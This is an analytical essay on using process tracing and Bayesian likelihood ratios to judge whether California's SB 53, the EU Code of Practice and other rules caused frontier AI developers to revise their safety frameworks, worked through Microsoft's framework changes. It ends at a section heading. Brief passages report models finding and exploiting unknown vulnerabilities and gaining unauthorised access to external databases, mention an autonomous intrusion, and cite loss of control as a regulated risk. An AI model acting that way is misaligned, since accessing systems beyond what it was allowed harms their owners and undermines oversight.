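# Did the Law Cause It? Tracing How Individual Frontier AI Developers Responded to New AI Rules

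## The question, the rules and the rival explanations

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Until 2025 they largely decided for themselves how to test their models for catastrophic risks and how much to publish about the results. Two sets of rules have since narrowed that freedom. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The European Union issued a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

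The question here is whether one of these rules made a particular company change its behaviour, which is narrower than whether AI regulation works. Social scientists study such questions with process tracing, which means inferring what caused an outcome in one case from evidence about the steps that led to it. No published study appears to have applied the method, under that name, to a frontier developer, so anyone who wants an answer about one of these companies has to work it out from the public record.

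A developer might publish a new safety document in the last days of December 2025, just before SB 53 takes effect on 1 January 2026 and requires a document of that kind. The timing alone can't show whether the law caused the document. The company may have promised it months earlier, written it mainly for European regulators, or needed it for a model it was about to release. xAI's record contains a case much like this one.

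### A counterfactual about one company

If SB 53 caused the document, then without the law the same company, with the same staff, models and competitors, would not have published it, or would have published it later or with different contents. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. The usual substitute is to compare the company before and after the law, but this counts the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime as effects of the law, and in AI a great deal changes in a few months.

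The claim also has to specify what the law supposedly caused. Suppose the company had a draft it planned to publish in March, but rushed it out the previous December to meet the deadline. The law caused the earlier publication date but not the document's existence, and it may not have affected any of the content. Much discussion of companies "responding to regulation" fails to distinguish between these effects.

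Two complications come up repeatedly. A law can have effects before it is in force, because companies read bills and prepare for them, so a change that precedes the effective date may still be due to the law. Two laws can also each be enough to cause the same change. If SB 53 and the EU Code would each have led a company to write a framework on its own, then removing just one leaves the framework in place, and by the simple counterfactual test neither caused it. In that case, it makes sense to ask what the company would have done with neither rule, and to treat the two as a joint cause unless some detail of the framework fits only one.

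### Text, disclosure and testing

Most of the evidence comes from safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does at each risk level. Typically the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, defines a threshold for it, and commits to stronger safeguards for any model that crosses the threshold. A system card is the report a company publishes with a particular model, describing how it applied the framework, including the tests it ran and the safeguards it used.

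A law might change the text of a company's framework, what the company discloses, or the testing it does. Each outcome needs a separate verdict because one can change without the others. A company can rewrite its whole framework and run the same tests as before. It can start publishing the results of a test it has run for years. It can also start a new test and tell only a regulator.

Outsiders can compare two versions of a framework line by line, but they learn about testing almost entirely through what the company discloses. If a system card in February reports a cyberattack evaluation that the previous autumn's card lacked, the company may have begun running the evaluation or merely begun reporting it. The evidence can therefore support a confident verdict about disclosure but only a very weak one about testing, which matters most for safety.

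### What SB 53 requires

The definitions and duties below come from the copy of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

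A large developer must publish a framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

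A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information counts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office also receives summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

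Nothing in this list prescribes a particular test. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the Act, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a design that trusts companies to devise suitable risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. SB 53 therefore directly governs what companies write and disclose. It affects testing indirectly, because a company that commits to an evaluation in its framework violates the law if it skips that evaluation.

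That route could work against the law's purpose. A company that faces a penalty for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less, or more vaguely. So a tracer should be ready to find that SB 53 weakened a framework.

The Act also determines how much evidence outsiders get. Frameworks, justifications and transparency reports are public, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services need not produce its first anonymised summary of incidents until 1 January 2027. The 30-day justification is the most useful item for tracing because the company must give a dated reason for a change. However, the company writes it and can justify the change on its merits without mentioning that a lawyer asked for it.

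### What the EU Code requires

The EU AI Act places duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code sets out how to meet them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still binds it, so it has to show by other adequate means that it complies.

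Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, unredacted access to the framework and each update within five business days of approving them internally. They must also assess every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason for doubt, whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it.

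The company must give the AI Office a separate Model Report for each model by the time the model reaches the European market, or up to 15 business days later if it files an interim version. For its most capable models it generally updates the report at least every six months. It must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm: two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death.

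The Code goes further into testing than SB 53 does. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment, with model evaluations, before it places a model on the market, and run lighter evaluations at set points along the way. According to METR, companies should also bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed, and the Code recommends giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days of access. Both regimes require companies to cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the Code adds harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or among powerful decision-makers. SB 53 has no such requirement, so it is an unlikely explanation when a company adds manipulation to its framework.

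Much less of this reaches the public. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The changelog would be the best document for tracing the Code's effects, but a company can share it with the AI Office alone. The absence of any mention of changes on a company's website is therefore weak evidence that the Code had no effect there.

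The timing also makes causes harder to identify. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Act help pages explain that, in between, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, which it still prefers to use first. A revision in the spring of 2026 might have resulted from one of those dialogues, with no visible event to mark it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on schedule. For models already on the market when the duties began, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from a technology law society, gives 2027 as the start of enforcement.

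EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. On money alone, the European rules give a large developer a much stronger reason to change, though a lawsuit by California's Attorney General would cost a company more than the fine.

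### New York, Illinois and the calendar

Two other states have followed California, but neither law is in force yet. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely repeats SB 53, but it requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

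Illinois's governor signed a similar law on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028 they must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 1 September 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026), so the rules that could have shaped companies' behaviour in this period are mainly Californian and European.

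The timeline for SB 53 starts before the governor signed it. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), dates the amendments that created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to 5 September 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the final Senate vote on 13 September.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Commission issues the final EU Code |
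| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 5 September 2025 | Amendments create the Act within SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | New York's governor signs the final RAISE Act |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs the state's AI safety law |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement begins |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE takes effect; Illinois disclosure statements begin |
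| 1 January 2028 | Illinois framework and audit duties begin |

A developer writing a framework in June 2025 could have anticipated a California law in general terms, but could not have responded to wording that legislators added in September. Developers could have responded to that wording in a November 2025 revision. So far, they can only have anticipated the rules in New York and Illinois.

### The rival explanations

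A rival explanation is a cause, other than the law under study, that could have produced the same change. Seven matter for frontier developers: another law, the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, an incident, public criticism, competitors' behaviour, new capabilities in the company's models, and plans the company had made before the law.

The most common rival explanation is another law, because the regimes overlap heavily. When SB 53 took effect, signatories of the EU Code had already been required to maintain a framework for five months. The American state laws overlap even more, with lists of framework topics that are almost word for word the same. Telling the laws' effects apart usually depends on where the rules differ: harmful manipulation, the deadlines for reporting incidents, and California's public justification versus the EU Code's changelog.

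The Seoul commitments are older than all of these laws. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks were to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Although the commitments carried no penalty, they are a good explanation for a framework that first appeared around the Paris deadline, but a poor one for a revision ten months later that follows the headings of a statute.

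An incident can prompt a company to act regardless of what the law requires, and it can happen close to the date a rule takes effect. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a European trade association's complaint that "the first autonomous intrusion on record" came only days before the Commission gained its power to fine. If a developer tightened its cyber safeguards in August 2026, either the intrusion or the enforcement date could explain the change, and timing alone would not show which did.

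The effect of public criticism is harder to separate from the effect of law, because the same people often criticize companies and write the laws. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators wrote that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. If a company improved its system cards after reading that, it might have been trying to meet the legal duty or to avoid embarrassment.

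Competitors matter because no company wants to be the only one without a framework or to keep a burdensome commitment that its rivals have dropped. But competitive pressure can also be part of the law's effect. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the EU Code defines best practice as what frontier developers accept among themselves. A company that copies a competitor's threshold may be following the market or doing what its lawyers think the rules now require.

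New capabilities raise a similar problem. A model that becomes much better at finding software vulnerabilities gives its developer a reason to write new thresholds and run new tests, with or without a regulator. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues observe that in the year after SB 53 passed, hypothetical risks became documented as models found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The law would have had its first effects in that same year. The EU Code also treats a material change in capabilities as a ground for reassessing the framework, so a new capability may prompt a revision that the Code then requires the company to record.

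Of the rival explanations, plans made before the law deserve the most weight at the outset, and the best evidence for them comes from the legislators. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, and New York's legislators repeated the point in RAISE. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit. The law therefore can't have caused companies like these to have a framework, though it could still have caused particular clauses, dates or tests. It is more plausible that the law caused a company that had published little to adopt a framework.

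California's legislators wrote their requirements with the industry's existing frameworks in view. When a company's framework closely matches the statute, part of the match may therefore come from legislators copying the companies, so resemblance alone does not show that the company copied the law.

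## How evidence from one case can support or refute a cause

Timing and resemblance are both weak evidence that a law changed a company's framework. Process tracing helps researchers work out what stronger evidence would look like and how much each piece should change their conclusion. Statistical methods are of little use here because only a few companies train frontier models and the same rules cover most of them, so there is no large group of similar companies outside the rules to compare them with.

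Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, credits the political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett with the leading role in developing process tracing. Collier teaches the method through "Silver Blaze", a story in which Sherlock Holmes investigates the death of a racehorse trainer, treating the suspects as hypotheses and the clues as evidence.

In *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (2012), Mahoney frames the general question as "Was X a cause of Y in case Z?" To show that it was, a researcher has to establish that X happened, that Y happened afterwards, and that X helped to cause Y. Establishing the first two can take most of the effort. Before anyone can explain why a company weakened a commitment, they need to know what the old commitment was, what replaced it and when. Collier similarly argues that a researcher can't analyse a process without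 good descriptions of it at particular moments.

To judge whether one event caused another, Mahoney explains, researchers combine an observation from the case with a generalisation they already accept. Suppose a company's new framework contains an odd phrase that also appears in a statute. The observation is the shared phrase, and the generalisation is that two groups of writers rarely come up with the same odd phrase independently. Together they suggest copying, but not who copied whom. Mahoney warns that a mistaken generalisation can invalidate the inference.

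Breaking the cause into steps also helps. If SB 53 changed a framework, somebody at the company read the bill, noticed a gap, drafted new text and got a manager to approve it. Any of these steps may leave a trace, such as an email, a job advertisement for a compliance lawyer or a dated draft. The finished document can contain traces too. Wang (2026) argues that different causes may produce the same type of outcome but usually leave different features in it. Both a law and a competitor's example could lead a company to revise its framework, but only the law is likely to leave a 30-day statutory deadline in the text.

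### The four tests

Stephen Van Evera named the tests in a 1997 guide to methods for political scientists. Bennett and Collier later classified them by whether an explanation must pass the test to remain possible and whether passing is enough to accept it. The table gives Collier's account of each result, with an invented example for the claim that a law caused a company's change.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Effect on rivals | Example: did the law cause the change? |
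|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | It stays relevant, without confirmation | It becomes slightly weaker | Passing weakens them slightly; failing strengthens them slightly | The company published its new framework in the month the law took effect |
| Hoop | It stays relevant, without confirmation | The researcher eliminates it | Passing weakens them somewhat; failing strengthens them somewhat | The company made the change after the legal requirement became known |
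| Smoking-gun | The researcher accepts it | It becomes somewhat weaker | Passing weakens them substantially; failing strengthens them somewhat | In a dated email, a manager orders the change because the law requires it |
| Doubly decisive | The researcher accepts it | The researcher eliminates it | Passing eliminates them; failing strengthens them substantially | A complete record of the decision shows that the law was the only reason anyone gave |

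The hoop test in the table rules out SB 53's wording as the cause of anything a company did before September 2025. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the wording was the cause, since everything the company did afterwards passes. Finding the manager's email would come close to settling the matter, but its absence is weak evidence because companies seldom publish their email.

Outsiders almost never have the complete record that a doubly decisive test needs. Collier reports that Bennett suggests combining tests that together support one explanation and eliminate the others. Several straw-in-the-wind tests can also add up to important evidence if they all favour the same explanation.

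The labels depend on what the researcher already knows. In "Silver Blaze", Holmes finds an unusual knife with the dead trainer, who turns out to have been planning to harm the horse. Collier notes that the knife is a smoking gun if the researcher thinks it extraordinarily odd for a trainer to carry one, but only a straw in the wind if the researcher thinks it slightly unusual. Likewise, a company's statement that it acted "to comply with the law" is strong evidence if companies say this only when it is true, but much weaker if they say it whenever a law gives them a convenient reason.

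Mahoney adds that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that women in the Indian state of Kerala had relatively high status. If so, women there should have had relatively high rates of literacy and survival, and they did. Because those rates were unusual in India, Mahoney treats passing this test as real support for the claim. Passing would have provided almost no support if every state had similar rates.

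Smoking-gun tests also vary in how much failing them counts against a hypothesis. Drèze and Sen also considered whether people in Kerala consumed few calories. A high rate of severe undernutrition would have confirmed this, and such rates were common elsewhere in India, but Kerala's was comparatively low. Mahoney argues that when a confirming sign is common, its absence counts heavily against the hypothesis. Similarly, if a company routinely names the law behind each change to its framework but names none for a particular change, the omission counts against the idea that a law caused it. The omission would be much weaker evidence if the company never explained its changes.

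Bennett and Checkel (2015), in *Process Tracing*, advise researchers to be equally tough on every explanation, according to the *Process tracing briefing* from TASO, a British education research centre. They warn against testing a favoured explanation first and using others only to cover what it fails to explain. Someone who starts by assuming the law caused a change will find a law close in time to almost every change, because legislators and regulators were busy throughout this period. The claim that a company would have acted anyway needs just as much evidence, such as an earlier draft, a public promise or a similar change at a company the law doesn't cover.

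### When several causes are at work

Collier's table shows how each test affects rival explanations on the assumption that only one explanation can be true, so support for one counts against the rest. In *Relationships Among Rivals* (2017), the political scientist Sherry Zaks objects that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science. She sets out a typology of how rival explanations can relate to each other and applies it to an existing study of the Fashoda Crisis, a confrontation between Britain and France in 1898. When she dropped the assumption that only one explanation could be right, the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions. Collier accepted the point in a 2019 note to his article, writing that the tests are far more valuable when researchers allow for these other relationships.

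Compatible causes are common in AI regulation. A company may plan to add a new risk to its framework because its models have improved, then publish the framework earlier because of a legal deadline. A memo about the models' abilities would be excellent evidence that the improvement was a cause, but it would not be evidence against the deadline. Two laws might also each lead a company to add a clause to the same document.

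When a change has several causes, it is more useful to ask whether the company would have made it without the law, in this form and at about this time, than to look for the one real cause. Only one answer, yes or no, can be true, even if the law was just one of the causes.

The claim that a change would have happened without the law covers many different explanations, including earlier plans, competition, public criticism and convenience. Evidence that rules out one of them may not affect the others.

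### Putting numbers on the tests

The four tests divide evidence into types, but the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can express the degrees:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times as probable one explanation seemed as its rival before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the probability if the rival is true. If an email is 30 times as probable when the law caused a change as when it didn't, and the prior odds were 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 30 to 1. The probability that the law caused the change is then 30/31, or about 97%.

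Failing a test is also evidence, with its own ratio. The next table shows the four tests in these terms, using invented probabilities and even starting odds.

| Test | Chance of passing if the law was the cause | Chance of passing if it was not | Ratio after passing | Ratio after failing | Probability of the law after passing / failing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 60% / 40% |
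| Hoop | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.65 | 0.025 | 62% / 2% |
| Smoking-gun | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 | 97% / 41% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.01 | 99% / 1% |

In a hoop test, the explanation almost guarantees the evidence, so failing to find it counts heavily against the explanation. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely under the rival explanation, so finding it is strong support. Mahoney's refinements follow from the same arithmetic. Cutting the rival's chance of passing a hoop test from 0.60 to 0.10 makes the test harder and raises the ratio after passing from 1.65 to 9.9. If the chance of finding a smoking gun when the law was the cause rises from 0.30 to 0.90, the ratio after failing drops from 0.71 to 0.10. Both changes bring the test closer to a doubly decisive one.

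In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) argue that researchers should use this reasoning openly in place of the four tests. They treat a probability as the degree of belief a rational person would hold given limited information, so it makes sense to assign one to an event that happened only once. To demonstrate this, they reanalyzed Fairfield's study of how unequal democracies tax economic elites, replacing its process-tracing tests with explicit Bayesian analysis.

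In a 2022 book, Fairfield and Charman express likelihood ratios in decibels, the unit familiar from the loudness of sound. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, give the conversion:

decibels = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 1 favours neither side and scores 0. Each tenfold increase in the ratio adds 10 decibels, and evidence for the rival gets a negative score. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, a ratio of 5 is about 7, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30, which is the score Fairfield and Charman give to a smoking gun in "Silver Blaze". Because the scale is logarithmic, researchers can add scores instead of multiplying ratios, and they can convert the prior odds to the same scale and add those too.

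Adding the scores is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. A company might say in its changelog, a blog post and an interview that it made a change because of the law. If one communications team prepared all three statements, they are close to a single piece of evidence, and counting each in full would greatly overstate the evidence that the law caused the change.

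### A worked example: Microsoft's review interval

Microsoft's first *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), published that February, promised "an explicit discussion" every six months of how the framework might need to improve. A year later, the revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) changed this to at least once every twelve months. In the changelog, Microsoft writes that it made the change "to align with regulatory obligations", under a heading that mentions the EU Code, New York's RAISE Act and SB 53 together.

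The change loosened a commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change between versions, classes it as a weakening that Microsoft only partly announced, because the word "adjusting" in the changelog doesn't show whether the commitment became looser or stricter.

The legal duties did not force Microsoft to loosen anything. SB 53 and the EU Code require a review at least every twelve months, so a company that reviews its framework every six months easily meets that requirement. RAISE had not yet taken effect.

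The rules could still have caused the change. Compliance staff may prefer one annual review that serves every regulator. Because SB 53 penalises broken promises, a voluntary six-month cycle also carries a legal risk with no legal benefit. The claim to test is therefore that Microsoft would have kept the six-month interval without these rules, and the rival claim is that it would have lengthened the interval anyway.

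Before considering the changelog entry, we assume even odds that the rules caused the change. We also assume that Microsoft would have written something like this entry with probability 0.5 if the rules were the cause and 0.02 if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then 25, or about 14 decibels, and the probability that the rules caused the change rises to 96%. With 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the ratio is 3, or just under 5 decibels, and the probability rises to 75%. All four assumed probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often companies cite the law in such circumstances.

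Most of the disagreement is about how readily a company would use the law as an excuse. If Microsoft found the six-monthly discussions a nuisance, "to align with regulatory obligations" would be a more respectable reason to give than "to save time". If 20% of companies in that position would look for a legal excuse, and half of those would choose words like these, the probability of the changelog entry under the rival explanation is 0.1. If only 4% would look for one, it is 0.02. Arguing about those percentages is more useful than arguing about whether the changelog "proves" anything.

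The starting odds also matter. A sceptic who began at 3 to 1 against the rules being the cause would end at an 89% probability that they were with the ratio of 25, and 50% with the ratio of 3.

The new interval also matches the legal one exactly. This is an easy hoop test, because a company relaxing a six-month cycle for its own reasons would quite likely choose a year too. If the match had a probability of 0.9 if the law caused the change and 0.6 under the rival explanation, it would multiply the odds in favor of the law by only 1.5. The match also isn't fully independent of the changelog entry, since a company that wanted to cite the law would have picked an interval that fitted it.

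Another entry in the same changelog is more informative. Microsoft used to repeat its "deeper capability assessment", the full test for dangerous capabilities, at least every six months. It now repeats the assessment only when there are material changes to a deployed model's risk profile, and it attributes this change to "emerging industry standards". Microsoft therefore loosened two schedules in one revision but cited the law for only one of them. This makes it a little less likely that the company uses the law as an excuse whenever it relaxes a requirement, although it may have had no legal rule to cite for the assessments.

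The entry on assessments bears on a separate question, whether the new rules caused Microsoft to schedule fewer full tests. The entry does not credit regulation. Microsoft credited regulation elsewhere in the list, so it would probably have done so here if regulation had caused the change. Checking for that credit is close to Mahoney's easy smoking-gun test. If the chance of Microsoft crediting regulation was 0.8 if regulation was the cause and 0.05 if it was not, the likelihood ratio for the missing credit is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers a prior probability of 50% to 17%. This change matters more for safety than the review interval does, and the evidence that a law caused it is poor. Microsoft kept a lighter screening of its models at least every six months in both versions.

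From the record, we can be moderately confident that the new rules helped lengthen the review interval, but we can't tell which rule did so. SB 53 and the EU Code have the same interval, and Microsoft named them together, so the evidence is about equally probable whichever rule was the cause. It is therefore sensible to treat them as a joint cause.

Other parts of the revision carry clearer marks of particular rules:

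- **Publication.** Microsoft now promises to publish all material revisions within 30 days of adopting them. Before, it published updates at the time of adoption "where appropriate". The 30-day limit comes from SB 53, not the EU Code.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Microsoft added this to its list of tracked capabilities, which points to the EU Code rather than SB 53.
- **Scope.** The 2026 framework applies Microsoft's initial screening to any model covered by frontier requirements in the EU AI Act, SB 53 or RAISE. Microsoft could not have written that sentence without the laws. But the 2025 version already covered any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 53, so the wording may have changed more than the set of models.

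The addition of manipulation also shows that a developer can add a risk to its written policy before working out how to test for it. Microsoft set no risk thresholds for manipulation or for loss of control, which it added at the same time, and wrote that it was still researching how to evaluate models for both risks before deployment.

### The dispute over the numbers

Choosing different plausible inputs was enough to move Microsoft's case from 75% to 96%. Critics of Bayesian process tracing regard this sensitivity as a serious defect. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, examined four claims made for the method: that it permits causal inference from research in which theory and evidence develop together, that the order in which researchers weigh evidence doesn't matter, that it lets them deal fully with rival explanations, and that it prevents confirmation bias and explanations invented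 after the fact. She found it a useful framework for developing theory and evidence together, but concluded that in its current state it "introduces more bias than it corrects for" in many respects.

Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2022) defended the method in *Understanding Bayesianism* and sought to clarify points they thought Zaks had misunderstood, including mutually exclusive hypotheses, the weight of evidence and comparisons among more than two explanations. Zaks replied in *Return to the Scene of the Crime* (2022), where she used a simple example to test whether the existing literature gives a reasonable scholar the tools to analyze even the most straightforward case rigorously.

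López and colleagues think the exchange did not solve the main problem of where the probabilities should come from. They illustrate it with an invented study of why democracy broke down in a country. Nine of the researcher's twelve observations favour the theory that elites helped an authoritarian leader into power, and three favour the rival theory that weak institutions failed to stop him. One of the nine is a secret memo describing the elites' plan.

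The researcher gives each ordinary observation a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the theory it supports, and gives the memo 50. Eight ordinary observations and the memo support the elite theory, and three ordinary observations count against it, so the combined ratio is 5⁸ × 50 × (1/5)³, or 156,250. Starting from even odds, this makes the elite theory nearly certain. A peer agrees on which theory each observation supports but would give the ordinary ones only 1.5 and the memo only 2. The combined ratio is then about 15.2, and the probability of the elite theory falls to about 94%.

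Most of the gap between the two scholars' results comes from multiplication. They differ by a factor of only a little over three on each ordinary observation, but by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole set. A researcher who is slightly generous with each of many weak clues can therefore end up extremely confident.

The example can also support the use of explicit ratios. Both scholars still favour the elite theory, and because both wrote down their ratios, a reader can see exactly where they disagree. A researcher who writes only that the evidence "strongly suggests" a cause has made similar judgements without showing them. But the example does rule out taking a figure like 156,250 at face value. For claims about AI companies, giving a range of ratios, with the reasons behind each end, is more honest than giving a single probability.

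### Counting observations instead of weighing them

López and colleagues propose to base the calculation on the count of nine against three, which both scholars accept. They imagine a pool of all the observations the researcher could have made. More than half of that pool should favour the elite theory if it is right, and at most half should if the rival is right. They then calculate the probability, under each claim, of drawing twelve observations of which nine favour the elite theory.

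Neither claim fixes the exact share of favourable observations, so the method has to average over many possible shares. For the elite theory it gives equal weight to every share between one half and one, and the probability of a nine-to-three split comes out at 0.147. For the rival it makes two calculations:

- The *uniform-weights* calculation gives equal weight to every share from zero to one half. The split then has a probability of 0.0071, and dividing 0.147 by that gives a ratio of 20.67.
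- The *worst-case* calculation puts the share at exactly one half, the value that suits the rival best. The probability rises to 0.0537 and the ratio falls to 2.73.

Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. López and colleagues set the rival aside only if the uniform-weights figure is at least 20 and the worst-case figure is above 1, and the invented study narrowly passes. Twenty is a conventional threshold for strong evidence. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a ratio of 20 leaves the rival with a probability below 5%.

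The result is also fragile. If the researcher's search was even 1% more likely to turn up an observation favouring the elite theory than one favouring the rival, the uniform-weights figure drops from 20.67 to 20, the edge of the threshold. A correlation of 0.02 between every pair of observations reduces it to 13.78. Two other reasonable ways of weighting the possible shares give 7.35 and 28.08.

By default, the method ignores differences in the strength of individual observations, which the four tests were designed to capture, so a secret memo counts the same as a newspaper article. Researchers can instead treat the memo as several ordinary observations, and a weight of ten raises the two figures to 2,337 and 143.3. But choosing the weight requires the kind of judgement the method was meant to avoid. López and colleagues accept this and recommend checking whether the conclusion depends on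 the weight.

The weight given to one piece of evidence can change whether an explanation passes, as it did in one of the re-analysed studies. Tommaso Pavone and Øyvind Stiansen had argued that Norwegian policymakers shaped a 2019 reform of social benefits to avoid judicial review. Like the question about AI developers, this is a claim about people acting in anticipation of legal trouble. Seven observations supported their explanation and four counted against it, giving ratios of 4.16 and 0.83, so it failed both thresholds. One of the seven was a letter stating outright that the threat of litigation was the reason for the change. Counting the letter as five ordinary observations raised the ratios to 25.04 and 2.89, enough to pass.

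Microsoft's changelog entry would not be enough on its own either. With one observation in favour and none against, the formulas give a uniform-weights ratio of 3 and a worst-case ratio of 1.5. It takes four observations, all on the same side, to get past 20. Public records about a single clause in a company's framework will often contain fewer than four independent observations, so the method will usually return "not enough evidence" for this kind of question, however strong one document is.

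It is also limited to comparing two explanations at a time. It excludes observations that favour neither and assigns each of the rest to one side, so a revision that follows both a new law and a jump in a model's abilities doesn't fit well. It assumes an unbiased search for evidence, which is doubtful for AI companies because they publish the reasons they are happy to give and send some of the most useful documents only to regulators. This could hide a law's influence as easily as exaggerate it.

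Two of the same researchers, López and Bowers (2025), had earlier tried to avoid prior odds by calculating a p-value in *Experimental reasoning in process tracing*. The p-value is the probability, if the rival were true, of getting evidence at least as favourable to a theory as the evidence observed. Suppose two interviews both support the theory. López and Bowers imagine an urn containing those two observations and three unseen ones that fit the rival, the smallest majority the rival could have. Someone drawing two observations at random would get both favourable ones in one draw out of ten. The p-value is therefore at most 0.10, because a larger majority for the rival would make it smaller. It measures how surprising the interviews would be if the rival were true, but it does not give the probability that the rival is true.

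## Building a dated record of what companies published

A hoop test on timing is only as reliable as its dates, and the dates of safety frameworks are easy to get wrong. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025. Zhu dates it to 3 February 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) gives 10 July as the publication date of the final EU Code. Meta could have been responding to the final Code if the Institute's date is right, but not if Zhu's is. The Institute's date may be that of a later upload of the same document.

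A document timeline helps prevent this kind of mistake. It is a dated list of every version of a company's framework, set beside the laws, drafts and other events that might explain the changes. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu collected the framework versions of the twelve companies that published them after the Seoul summit, and released the files so other researchers can check them.

### Finding every version

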